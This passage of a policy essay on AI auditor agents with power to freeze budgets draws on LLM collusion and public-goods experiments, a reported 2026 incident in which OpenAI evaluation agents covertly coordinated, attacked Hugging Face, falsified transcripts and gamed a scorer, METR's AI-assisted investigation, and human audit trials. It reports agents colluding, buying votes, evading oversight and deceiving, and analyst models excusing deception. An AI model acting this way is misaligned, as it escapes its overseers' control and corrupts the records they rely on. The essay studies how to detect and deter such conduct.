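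An auditor's freeze doesn't require the agent to revise its work, so the result applies only indirectly. It becomes relevant if staff won't lift the freeze until the agent has revised its work to the auditor's satisfaction. A narrower condition would be better, such as requiring the agent to cancel the server rental but leave the rest of the task alone.

### Fines and suspensions in a simulated market

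Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested whether penalties stop AI agents from colluding. They used a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output determines the price. Two AI-run firms sell products A and B. One makes A for $40 and B for $50, and the other makes A for $50 and B for $40.

In the earlier experiment that this study builds on, each product sells for $100 minus 50 cents for every unit sold. If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the product it makes more cheaply and 27 of the other. The price is about $63, and each firm earns $1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it makes more cheaply, it produces 60 units, sells them for $70 each and earns $1,800. The agents can't talk to each other, but each sees what the other produced and can learn to divide the market this way.

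The study compared three regimes. In the first, the firms' only goal was to maximise profit. In the second, their instructions also prohibited collusion and said that someone might monitor them. In the third, software watched the market and moved offenders up a published ladder of sanctions, from a warning to a fine to a suspension. In every round, each firm received a notice of its status, its penalties and how to regain good standing.

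The researchers used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each playing against itself and against the other two. That made six combinations and 90 runs per regime:

| | No rules | Written rules only | Rules with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score (0 to 4) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
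| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The penalties had a large effect (*d* = 1.28 compared with no rules, 1.21 with written rules), and collusion fell in all six combinations. Written rules alone made no reliable difference, and with two copies of GPT-5 Mini the average score rose from 2.93 to 3.60.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect with a condition much like the one in the inspection game:

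$$pS \geq \Delta\pi$$

Here *p* is the chance that evidence of collusion leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of that sanction, and Δ*π* is the extra profit from colluding, which is $356 a round in the example. The lowest fine took 35% of a firm's profit for the round. A colluding firm that earned $1,800 would keep $1,170, less than the $1,444 it could earn by competing.

This study is better evidence of deterrence than the simulations by Ye and Steinhardt, because it compares the agents' conduct with and without penalties. The models weren't retrained between rounds, so they must have been responding to what they read. But the firms with penalties also received regular feedback and advice. The study had no fourth group that got the notices but no fines, so it can't show how much the fines mattered.

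The collusion score can also miss collusion. It measures how far each firm specialises and how far one firm dominates each product, so two firms could follow the notices' advice to diversify and still collude. If each made 30 units of each product, the price would stay at $70 and each would earn $1,500, more than it could earn by competing, yet the score would be zero. One of the four signals the software monitored might catch this pattern, since the firms' outputs would be suspiciously similar. Lower profits suggest that the firms did compete more, but the fines account for some of the drop.

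Suspension, the sanction most like a budget freeze, forced a firm's production to zero for a fixed period, such as five rounds. The software issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. It rejected 244 other suspension requests because the suspicious pattern hadn't lasted long enough. So few suspensions can't explain much of the result, although the threat of suspension may have helped.

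Software with fixed thresholds made these decisions rather than an AI, so the arrangement is closer to a cap than to an auditor's judgement. An AI might have made worse decisions. In *ReguSim* (2026), a simulated financial market, the language models that were best at surveillance scored below a conventional trained detector that had the same evidence. *ReguSim* also shows why a firm should track how much work its agents get done. Some trading agents had few orders rejected partly because they traded little, and agents whose budgets could be frozen might also look well behaved by doing less.

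### Paying to punish free riders

Other simulations use the public-goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute but each player gains more by holding back. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), Seyedin, Yun and colleagues gave five AI agents 20 tokens each per round. The game multiplies whatever they put into a common pool by 1.6 and divides it equally among all five. If all five contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one keeps its 20 while the others contribute everything, it ends up with 45.6 and they get 25.6 each.

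One agent could serve as manager. It saw what each of the others had contributed and could spend its own tokens to punish or reward them. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target, so five were enough to cancel the 13.6 that a free rider gains.

In groups of five copies of Grok 3, agents contributed something in 16% of cases without a manager and in 100% with one. For Qwen Plus, the figure rose from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on whether the manager was permanent, elected or rotating, but the agents continued to break their promises about how much they would contribute.

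Most of this effect may come from communication rather than punishment, because only the agents with a manager could talk to each other. In a separate experiment without managers, communication raised Grok's cooperation from 4.5% to 95% and Qwen's to as much as 62%. The results also vary a lot between experiments. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash with neither a manager nor messages cooperated 96% of the time in one experiment and 55.5% in another. Seyedin and colleagues ran each setup only five times and give no variance estimates.

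A comparison of mixed groups is more convincing, because these agents could talk whether or not they had a manager. Without a manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every group with Qwen and by only half a point in the group without it. So enforcement seems to help mainly when a group contains a persistent free rider.

The elected managers also show how auditors could be captured by those they oversee. When the manager earned a salary of five tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering favours in exchange for votes. Claude and Qwen already did this and did it more often with a salary, while GPT-4o never did. In groups where every agent ran on the same model, the first elected manager won all the later elections. A firm would create similar incentives if it let audited teams choose their auditor or decide whether to keep it.

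Several models deceived slightly more when punishment was anonymous. Claude's share of deceptive messages rose from 0% to 2%, and Grok's from 0% to 4.3%. These differences are small enough to be noise, but stating the reason for a freeze takes little effort and gives an honest agent a chance to correct a mistake.

### Reluctance to punish

AI agents that can punish or reward each other mostly reward. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play 15 rounds of a similar game. In each round, every agent chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and one that didn't. Most results are averages of five runs. People in an earlier experiment gave 1.66 punishments for every reward, while no model gave more than 0.88.

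Some models cooperated well anyway. Llama 3.3 70B contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as the human players, and almost never punished anyone. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, contributed 5.4 tokens and was a free rider 69% of the time. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that better reasoning can make cooperation worse, but two of the five reasoning setups were run only once, and all the models are now old.

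In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to punish raised people's contributions in the final round by about 12 tokens, but AI agents of every size contributed between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens less. The agents also showed almost no tendency to retaliate after being punished, which suggests that they reacted little to punishment.

The Cournot agents did respond to sanctions, so not all AI agents are indifferent to them. The notices the Cournot agents received every round may have helped, because they stated the penalty and how to avoid it. That would fit the earlier finding that models respond more strongly to audit incentives when those incentives are explicit.

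The punishers in these games paid for each sanction, while an auditor agent can freeze a budget at no cost to itself. That cost can't fully explain their restraint, because Guzman Piedrahita's agents preferred rewards to punishments even when both cost the same. This preference and Seymour's 89% approval rate suggest that an AI supervisor with a choice of responses will tend to choose a lenient one. A firm can limit this by specifying which violations require a freeze.

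The firm should also write those rules itself. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compares groups of AI agents that write their own rules for a public-goods game with an outside optimiser that searches for effective ones. The groups were reluctant to introduce sanctions against their own members, while the optimiser adopted them.

### The missing trial of a budget freeze

None of these trials directly tests a discretionary budget freeze, though a trial of fixed budgets comes close. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) describes a randomised, placebo-controlled experiment that varies whether a coding agent's budget cap is enforced and whether the agent knows about the cap.

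| Trial | Who decided | Strongest power | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Project Vend) | AI agent | Refuse a request | None |
| Agachan and colleagues | AI agent | Order a revision | Manager without that power |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Fixed software | Suspend production | No rules, or written rules only |
| Seyedin and colleagues | AI agent | Deduct tokens | Groups without a manager |
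| *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* | Fixed software | Enforce a cap | Placebo |

The managers in the public-goods game had discretion, but the tokens they took away were only points, and the agents kept running. The managers also saw every contribution, so they never had to detect a hidden violation. The suspensions in the Cournot market did stop a firm from operating, but they involved no judgement by an AI.

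The firm with 10,000 tasks a day could run the missing trial in a test environment, where violations do no real harm. Whenever the auditor flagged a task to be frozen, software would randomly either freeze it or record the time and let it continue. With 575 flagged tasks a day, the frozen and unfrozen groups would each include about 40 offending tasks and 248 innocent ones. People would then sort the flagged tasks into offending and innocent without knowing which had been frozen.

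Comparing later spending and damage in offending tasks with and without a freeze would show how much of each a freeze prevents, and whether agents find another source of money. The same comparison for innocent tasks would show how much less work agents complete after a false freeze.

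## AI auditors in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The trials so far took place in a shop, a simulated market and a series of games. In July and August 2026, AI auditors helped investigate a real attack by other AI agents.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could exploit security flaws by running tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym. It switched off some of its usual safeguards and intended most agents to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on an internal service without permission. About 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public OpenAI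 model. Many had tasks that nobody could solve as intended. They soon worked out the answers by cheating but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, although OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible. According to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it had contacted Hugging Face three days earlier as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data.

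### How three people covered 1,300 transcripts

Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning, and a copy of the message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, estimates that the transcripts were as long as roughly 10,000 novels. Three people who each read a novel a day would need about nine years to read that much. The investigators therefore left most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though that model was involved in the attack.

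METR ran twelve searches, each for one kind of conduct, such as deceiving people or helping other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript piece by piece, listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the others, looked up some of the transcripts and wrote its conclusions. The investigators themselves read many of the messages, along with selected passages of the transcripts.

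All this used about $400,000 worth of credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Each of the twelve searches cost at most about $26 per transcript, but even $26 is about half the budget of a $50 task. An ordinary task would leave a much shorter transcript, but a firm that searches separately for many kinds of misconduct has to pay to have the transcript read each time.

The investigators' time remained a bottleneck. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow, and the investigators lacked the time to use much of the output from three of the twelve searches. OpenAI's filters against cyberattacks also hindered the analysis until the company let METR use GPT-5.6 Sol without them. Any auditor that examines hacking may need a similar exemption.

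### Missed data and invented differences

One analysis agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the records that agents had falsified, which METR found only through follow-up work. A later search for agents that had considered alerting a person to the misconduct returned ten cases, of which only three to six were real.

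The results also depended on how METR worded the question. Under a narrow definition, at least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also covered some other ways of tampering with the scorer. Of 1,300 agents, an auditor with the power to freeze budgets would stop at least 260 under the narrow definition and about 650 under the looser criteria.

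METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. Better prompts helped somewhat. But METR can't say how often its analysis agents were wrong, because nobody had a set of correct answers to check the agents' answers against.

The investigators could measure errors where the answers were easy to check. The transcripts didn't record when each action took place, so METR and its agents wrote a program to estimate the times. They tested it by hiding about 139,000 known times. The median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours, though METR warns that the test favoured periods with many known times. The investigators therefore knew roughly how far to trust these estimates, but they had no similar measure for the agents' judgements about deception.

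### The stolen credentials

METR's clearest example of bad judgement by an analysis agent is its account of an attack by another agent. The attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. The account did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive, which METR says made it substantially misleading.

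METR then had a second analysis agent review the episode. It concluded that the first agent may have overstated the concern, because the attacker had approval from "the board" and, as far as it knew, might have had the code owner's approval too. The board was the message board where the agents behind the attack had organised it. Albergotti compares this reasoning to giving a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because his fellow robbers approved the job.

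An auditor could have reached the right verdict by checking the credentials, the approval and the description of the change. The agent had no right to use the credentials, which were stolen. The approval came from other agents, which had no authority over the code, and the description did not match the change. The second reviewer seems to have counted the approval in the attacker's favour without considering who had given it.

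The second review would not have helped a firm that used these two agents as its auditors. Neither agent was likely to order a freeze, so requiring one vote or two would have made no difference. A person who read only the reviews might even have concluded that the first auditor was too strict.

METR saw no outright lie and no specific evidence that either agent had deliberately played down the deception. More generally, it found that GPT-5.6 Sol often uncritically adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript it was reading. Most of the transcripts came from the research model, so a preference by GPT-5.6 Sol for its own output can't explain most of this. The controlled studies of bias suggest other causes, such as leniency towards models from the same developer. But long transcripts full of an agent's justifications might sway any reader. METR could have learned more by giving the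 same transcripts to another developer's model, or by hiding the agents' reasoning and asking for a verdict on their actions alone.

### Analysts that might deceive

METR also worried that the analysis agents might deliberately mislead it, and admits that its method was not robust to this possibility. GPT-5.6 Sol had cooperated with other agents in the attack even though it knew the activity was out of bounds, and reading about that cooperation could have made it more inclined to collude. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but isn't confident that it would have caught them.

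Even so, METR judges that a similar investigation in the time available would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. According to Albergotti, one of the three investigators semi-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation". More time would have helped less than one might expect, because by his estimate each transcript was as long as seven or eight novels. Three people would have needed about five months to read even 59 of them, the number in the earlier example of a seeded test. Planting known violations and checking whether the analysis agents reported them would have been much quicker, but METR doesn't describe such a test.

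How far to trust a finding therefore depends on which way the analysts were likely to err. A sympathetic analyst may overlook deception but has no obvious reason to overlook good conduct, so it is fairly credible that hardly any agents considered alerting a person and none did. The finding that agents rarely tried to hide their conduct from people is weaker, because a lenient analyst would report it even if it were false. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression, but METR says its searches can't rule out much clearer examples of concealment.

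### Falsified records

Over 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified. METR found 96 such transcripts and expects there were somewhat more, because its search missed several it already knew about. All the falsified entries it found were small tests and easy to recognise. More sophisticated changes would be designed to be harder to detect, so METR can't rule them out.

A false record can mislead even an auditor with perfect judgement, along with every other auditor that relies on it. Suppose that 7 of the firm's 100 offending agents falsify the entries that would expose them. A single auditor that catches 80% of the others now freezes 74 agents instead of 80. Two auditors with independent errors, either of which can order a freeze, catch 89 instead of 96. Adding more auditors that rely on the same records could not bring the total above 93.

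A second record made by a different system can help show whether the first is complete. METR picked 100 messages at random from the copy of the message board and had an agent look for the moment when each was written. The agent found 93 of them in the transcripts. Another six seemed to come from agents whose transcripts METR had, although the exact action was missing, and one could not be traced. This showed that the set of transcripts was nearly complete but that many had small gaps. A firm could use invoices and network logs in the same way. Agents often edited other logs they could reach, but this did not affect the transcripts METR used, because a separate mechanism recorded those.

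In the cases METR saw, the agents that reasoned about tampering wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. They expected an AI to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. Expecting this didn't stop them from cheating, and some worked on changing the evidence instead. A firm that announces audits to deter misconduct should first make sure that its agents can't alter the records.

### Agents that risked their own tasks

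Some agents volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Others tried to recruit agents with little budget left. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score left to lose and that the result would help hundreds. Another agent still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance of success, but it decided that chance was already close to zero and agreed.

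Sanctions on single agents have little force in such a group. In the inspection game, a caught agent gains nothing from its violation. But if it has already shared what it learned, the group keeps the benefit after the freeze. An agent that values this benefit at *g* and has *L* left to lose is deterred only if

$$pdL > g$$

If *g* is 10 and *L* is 5, no audit rate is high enough. The agents most willing to take risks often had the least to lose, because their budgets had almost run out or they expected to fail anyway.

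Freezing one agent may not stop the work either. The agent that started the message board later passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The auditor therefore needs the power to freeze a whole group and close the channel its members use to communicate. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the internal service on 6 July, but agents set up a new one within days. On 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack, and activity fell sharply. METR doesn't know why they stopped, though a lack of useful results probably contributed to the fall in activity. Some of the remaining agents still gained administrator access to the internal service the next day.

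Freezing the whole group would have stopped about 500 agents that METR doesn't count as attackers. But all of them had used a forbidden channel, so a rule against unauthorised communication would have justified freezing them. A firm should write that rule down in advance, because judging each agent's part in an attack takes much longer than checking whether it used a forbidden channel.

### Alerts that didn't lead to a stop

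OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face if it had been running. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also ran a separate automatic review system on some of the transcripts after the incident and found that it would have flagged them. METR couldn't check either claim, because the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards was outside its scope.

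OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it had learned about the incident to improve the monitors for its review. Misconduct is easier to find once you know what happened, so any results that depend on this tuning are weak evidence of how the monitors would handle a new kind of attack. Readers would also need the false-alarm rate to judge those results. With 20,000 agents running, even a 1% rate could produce about 200 false alarms.

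Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring agents' reasoning offers little practical protection, because recognising misconduct in one transcript is different from raising useful alarms across millions. He is right about the difference, but his conclusion seems too strong for an attack this large. If a monitor had a 1% chance of catching each of the 700 attackers, independently of the others, it would have caught seven on average and almost certainly at least one. Staff could still have missed those seven among 200 false alarms, unless they noticed that all seven mentioned the same message board.

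On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using an earlier message board. On-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Another team had already seen agents using the board and reaching the internet without permission in late May. OpenAI's technical report says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of these messages in early July, when they dealt with an outage the agents had caused.

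So in June staff had both the evidence and the power to stop the agents, but they misjudged the situation. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI now plans to alert staff within 30 minutes and to pause work automatically if a problem remains unresolved. This would help when nobody answers an alert, but it might not have helped on 27 June, when staff looked into the alert and chose to let the agents continue.

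### METR's independence from OpenAI

The investigation also needed to be independent of OpenAI, which built the agents, but OpenAI set the dates and agreed on the seven questions with METR. OpenAI had asked METR to add one of them, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the misconduct. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information and decide whether METR could return for more data.

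METR had described what a thorough investigation would require in July, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. It received only part of this:

| What METR wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| To run all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
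| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | Nothing, as training was outside the scope |

Critics argue that such a report is not independent, because OpenAI could remove material and METR's access to future incidents depends on the company's goodwill. In their view, OpenAI gets credit for an outside investigation without facing real scrutiny. They also object to the small team, the narrow scope and the use of OpenAI's own model as an analyst. Some want compulsory investigations of companies after serious incidents.

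METR replies that it took no payment and accepted only the free credits, which is its standard policy. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what is noted in the report, and praises OpenAI for answering questions openly and sharing more data on request. METR concedes that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outside researchers in future "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its claims and conclusions.

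How METR obtained its data gives some support to both sides. OpenAI selected the first 285 or so transcripts, which contained only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. METR said so in its drafts and asked for a fuller set, which OpenAI provided on the third visit. METR learned only then that agents had falsified records. METR's request succeeded, but OpenAI could have refused, and the report would then have missed one of its most important findings. An auditor should choose its own sample, or at least be able to measure what is missing from the one it receives.

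The free credits seem a minor problem, because METR used them to do the work. Future access matters more, since METR can't investigate such incidents without it. In Tirole's terms, OpenAI controls something its auditor wants, even if nobody offers a bribe. The published report contains plenty that embarrasses OpenAI, so outright capture is unlikely. It is harder to know whether METR softened anything, or what it would have found if it had been free to ask about OpenAI's safeguards.

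The law may not have given METR a stronger position. Küsters thinks the incident probably falls outside the reporting rules of the EU's AI Act, because the act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

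## Audits of firms, officials and benefit claimants

METR could investigate the Hugging Face attack only on terms that OpenAI accepted. Auditors of factories and public works have long worked under similar pressure, and economists have tested ways to relieve it in randomised field trials.

### Who hires the auditor

In the Indian state of Gujarat, the more heavily polluting factories must send the regulator an audit every year, and each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes several rules meant to keep auditors honest. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a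 proper one at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

The researchers worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories in 2009 and 2010:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the work and left a small profit.
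- Engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some factories that were still under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand. Duflo and colleagues could therefore compare reports with reality in both groups. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit was as follows:

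| | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Reformed system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported only 7% of factories above the limit for these particles, while the back-checks found 59% above it. The auditors were evidently inventing readings low enough to show compliance but not so low as to raise suspicion. Across all pollutants, 29% of the old system's readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that by 23 percentage points, to about 5%.

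In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported higher pollution where the reform applied. So the terms of the job affected how honestly a firm reported, and the reform didn't work merely by attracting more honest firms.

The factories in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. The dirtiest factories accounted for the whole reduction, and most of it was in water pollution. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Better information changed behaviour only where it was likely to lead to a serious penalty, which fits the way the regulator punishes violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution exceeded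 ten times the limit.

The size of the reduction is uncertain because it depends heavily on a few very dirty factories under the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect fell to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings are real, since those factories had long records of violations.

### What the Gujarat trial can't separate

The researchers tested the four changes as a package because they had too few factories to test each one separately. Two non-randomised comparisons give hints about their separate effects. Reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect pay. Auditors who had recently been back-checked reported more accurately at factories under the old system, perhaps because they realised that back-checks could happen there too.

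Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories choose their auditors, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checks their work, auditors can take any extra pay without improving it. This is plausible, and if it is right, a firm that copies only the back-checks can't count on the same result.

Back-checks also worked well in Gujarat because false reports were so common. If 29% of an auditor's readings are false, 20 random back-checks have a 99.9% chance of exposing at least one. In the firm with 10,000 tasks a day, the auditor misses violations only occasionally, and 20 checks would probably find none of those misses, so testing it with planted violations like Rahman's would take less effort. Duflo and colleagues didn't need to plant anything, because real pollution varied enough to show whether the auditors were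 measuring it.

This kind of reform also can't affect work that nobody audits. About 30% of the factories in the trial filed no audit report in a given year, and the worst polluters may have been among them. The firm has the same problem if an agent can run a task without the auditor receiving its transcript.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from lower pollution, though they caution that this rests on strong assumptions. They also warn that the effects might weaken after two years, for example if the back-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

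### Raising the chance of an audit to 100%

The reform in Gujarat made audits that factories already had to submit more accurate. A trial in Indonesia changed how likely an audit was. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to build roads with government grants. A typical grant was about $8,800, more than the village's usual annual budget. The national audit agency normally audited about 4% of these projects. In 283 villages, selected at random by subdistrict, officials learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a village meeting.

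Olken measured theft independently of the auditors. After the villages finished their roads, his engineers dug holes in the roads to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel they contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Olken compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Some material always gets lost in construction, so he also built four short test roads to find out how much.

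About 28% of the spending on roads was missing in villages with the usual 4% chance of an audit, compared with about 19% in villages that expected an audit with certainty. Olken puts the overall reduction at about eight percentage points. The reduction for roads alone shrinks to five points and is no longer statistically significant when he accounts for the way he grouped the subdistricts before the draw. With culverts, retaining walls and similar works included, the reduction stays at about nine points.

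The threat of an audit seems to have caused this reduction, not the auditors' corrections. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, when villages already audited once did not differ significantly from villages still waiting for their first audit. The audit agency had also promised in writing to come, so unlike the police in Tsebelis's game, it couldn't ease off when officials behaved better.

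Nearly a fifth of the money still went missing even when an audit was certain. Villages that did better on the administrative checklist also had less missing money, which suggests that the auditors weren't simply corrupt or incompetent. They reported a problem in 90% of the villages, usually a procedural one. Half of the villages hadn't kept their expenditure ledger properly, and 17% lacked receipts. Such findings embarrass an official but don't prove theft, and prosecutions of village officials were rare.

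The audit rate was 100%, but the chance that an audit led to a serious penalty was low. Olken estimates that when audits were certain, only about 6% of spending was missing in villages whose head faced re-election within two years and so had more to lose from exposure. He didn't randomise the elections, so those villages may have differed in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that a firm gains little from having an auditor read every transcript if nobody acts on what it finds.

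Some officials may have found another way to profit. The auditors checked the accounts and the construction site but not who was hired, and relatives of the project's officials got more of the jobs in villages that expected an audit. Olken notes that officials who feared an audit may instead have wanted workers they could trust. There was a similar shift in Anthropic's shop, where Claudius gave fewer discounts but more refunds once it had a supervisor.

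### When villagers did the monitoring

Olken also tested whether villagers could curb corruption by officials. In some villages, his team handed out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials had to account for the money. In others, it also handed out anonymous comment forms. More people came, but the total amount of missing money hardly changed.

The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the method of estimation, but didn't reduce missing materials. Workers had more personal reason to ask about their own pay than about a layer of rock whose benefits everyone shared. Staff in a firm will probably also complain about their own frozen tasks more than they look for violations in other people's.

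Comment forms reduced missing spending by five to nine points when schools distributed them, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did. The forms returned through neighbourhood heads were also more favourable to the project, even though more money was missing. A firm that asks for feedback on its auditor should therefore choose the respondents itself, preferably at random, rather than let the managers of the audited teams choose them.

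Olken estimates that the audits had a net benefit to society of about $245 per village. Each audit cost about $335, before he counts the villagers' time and the economic cost of the taxes that paid for it.

### Auditors who can block spending in advance

Audits in Indonesia could only lead to punishment or recovery of the money after it was misused, but some public auditors can stop spending before it starts. In Italy, certain government decisions have no legal effect until the Court of Auditors has examined them. Foà (2026) describes the procedure in *Lo schema di decreto-legge per il Ponte sullo Stretto*. A magistrate examines the decision and raises any objections, and the ministries can reply, or withdraw the decision and correct it. If doubts remain, a panel of the Court rules. It may judge only whether the decision is lawful, not whether the money would be well spent. If the panel refuses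 to clear the decision, the decision still has no legal effect.

In August 2025, a committee of ministers approved the design and financial plan for a bridge over the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland. At the end of October, the Court refused to clear the decision, which committed €13.5 billion, according to L'Indipendente's *La Corte dei Conti ha fermato il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto* (2025). Giorgia Meloni, the prime minister, condemned the refusal as another intrusion by the judiciary. The reasons the Court published in November included breaches of EU directives, gaps in the environmental review and the lack of an opinion from the transport regulator, according to Prima Pagina News (2025). Foà explains that the Court also objected that the main technical opinion on the bridge dated from 1997.

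The government chose to legislate, although it could have corrected the decision within the ordinary procedure. It could also have asked the Court to register the decision "with reservation", which would have let it take effect but made the government answer for it in parliament. Foà criticises a draft decree from January 2026 that put the bridge company's chief executive in charge of coordinating the corrections. The draft also narrowed the Court's power to review the project and limited officials' financial liability. Prima Pagina News' *Dl Ponte Stretto* (2026) reports that the cabinet approved a decree on 5 February.

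But the refusal changed what the project's backers did. Pietro Ciucci, the chief executive, said in Quotidiano di Gela's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci* that his company hadn't thought the transport regulator's opinion necessary but had obtained it because the Court asked. The company also requested a new technical opinion. One objection was still open in autumn 2026. The government must hold a new international tender if the cost has risen by more than 50%, and CanaleSicilia's *Ponte sullo Stretto, il progetto definitivo torna all’esame del Cipess* (2026) says that the EU authorities had given no official answer on this. Guido Carlino, the Court's president, said at the opening of the University of Messina's 2026–27 academic year that the ministries hadn't yet sent a new decision, according to Tempostretto's *Ponte sullo Stretto, Carlino*.

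It's too early to say whether the Court saved Italy from an unlawful contract or mainly delayed a large project by more than a year. But two features of the case matter for auditor agents. The first is that registration with reservation lets someone overrule the auditor openly and take responsibility for it. A firm could copy this by letting a senior manager lift any freeze, as long as they give a signed reason in a record that nobody can alter.

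The second is a warning, because the Court could block the government's spending but the government could propose new limits on the Court's powers. In a firm, the manager whose agents keep getting frozen may likewise be able to edit the auditor's instructions or raise its threshold. The firm should give that power to someone else, and rule changes should apply only to future tasks, not to a freeze already in dispute.

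### Who audits an audit office

National audit offices also raise the question of who audits the auditor. Britain's National Audit Office audits government departments, and an outside accounting firm audits the office's own accounts. A parliamentary commission appoints the firm, so neither the office nor the departments choose it. The firm's audit shows whether the office handles its own money properly, but not whether the office's findings about other bodies' money are correct.

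Peer review comes closer. Auditors from other countries' audit offices read some of the office's finished work and judge whether it followed professional standards and had enough evidence for its conclusions. The US Government Accountability Office undergoes these reviews. Their obvious weakness is that the office usually invites its reviewers and agrees the scope with them, much as OpenAI did with METR. The reviewers may also expect the office to review them one day, which is a mild version of the circle of guards that Strulovici criticised.

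Peer reviewers who read an office's files rarely return to the factory or the road. Many of the false reports in Gujarat would have passed such a review, because the paperwork was in order and only the measurements were invented. The equivalent of peer review for an auditor agent is to read its explanations and check that they follow from the evidence it cites. The firm also needs back-checks that start from the original transcripts, network logs and invoices. It should withhold the auditor's verdict until the back-checker has reached its own.

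### Software that took people's money

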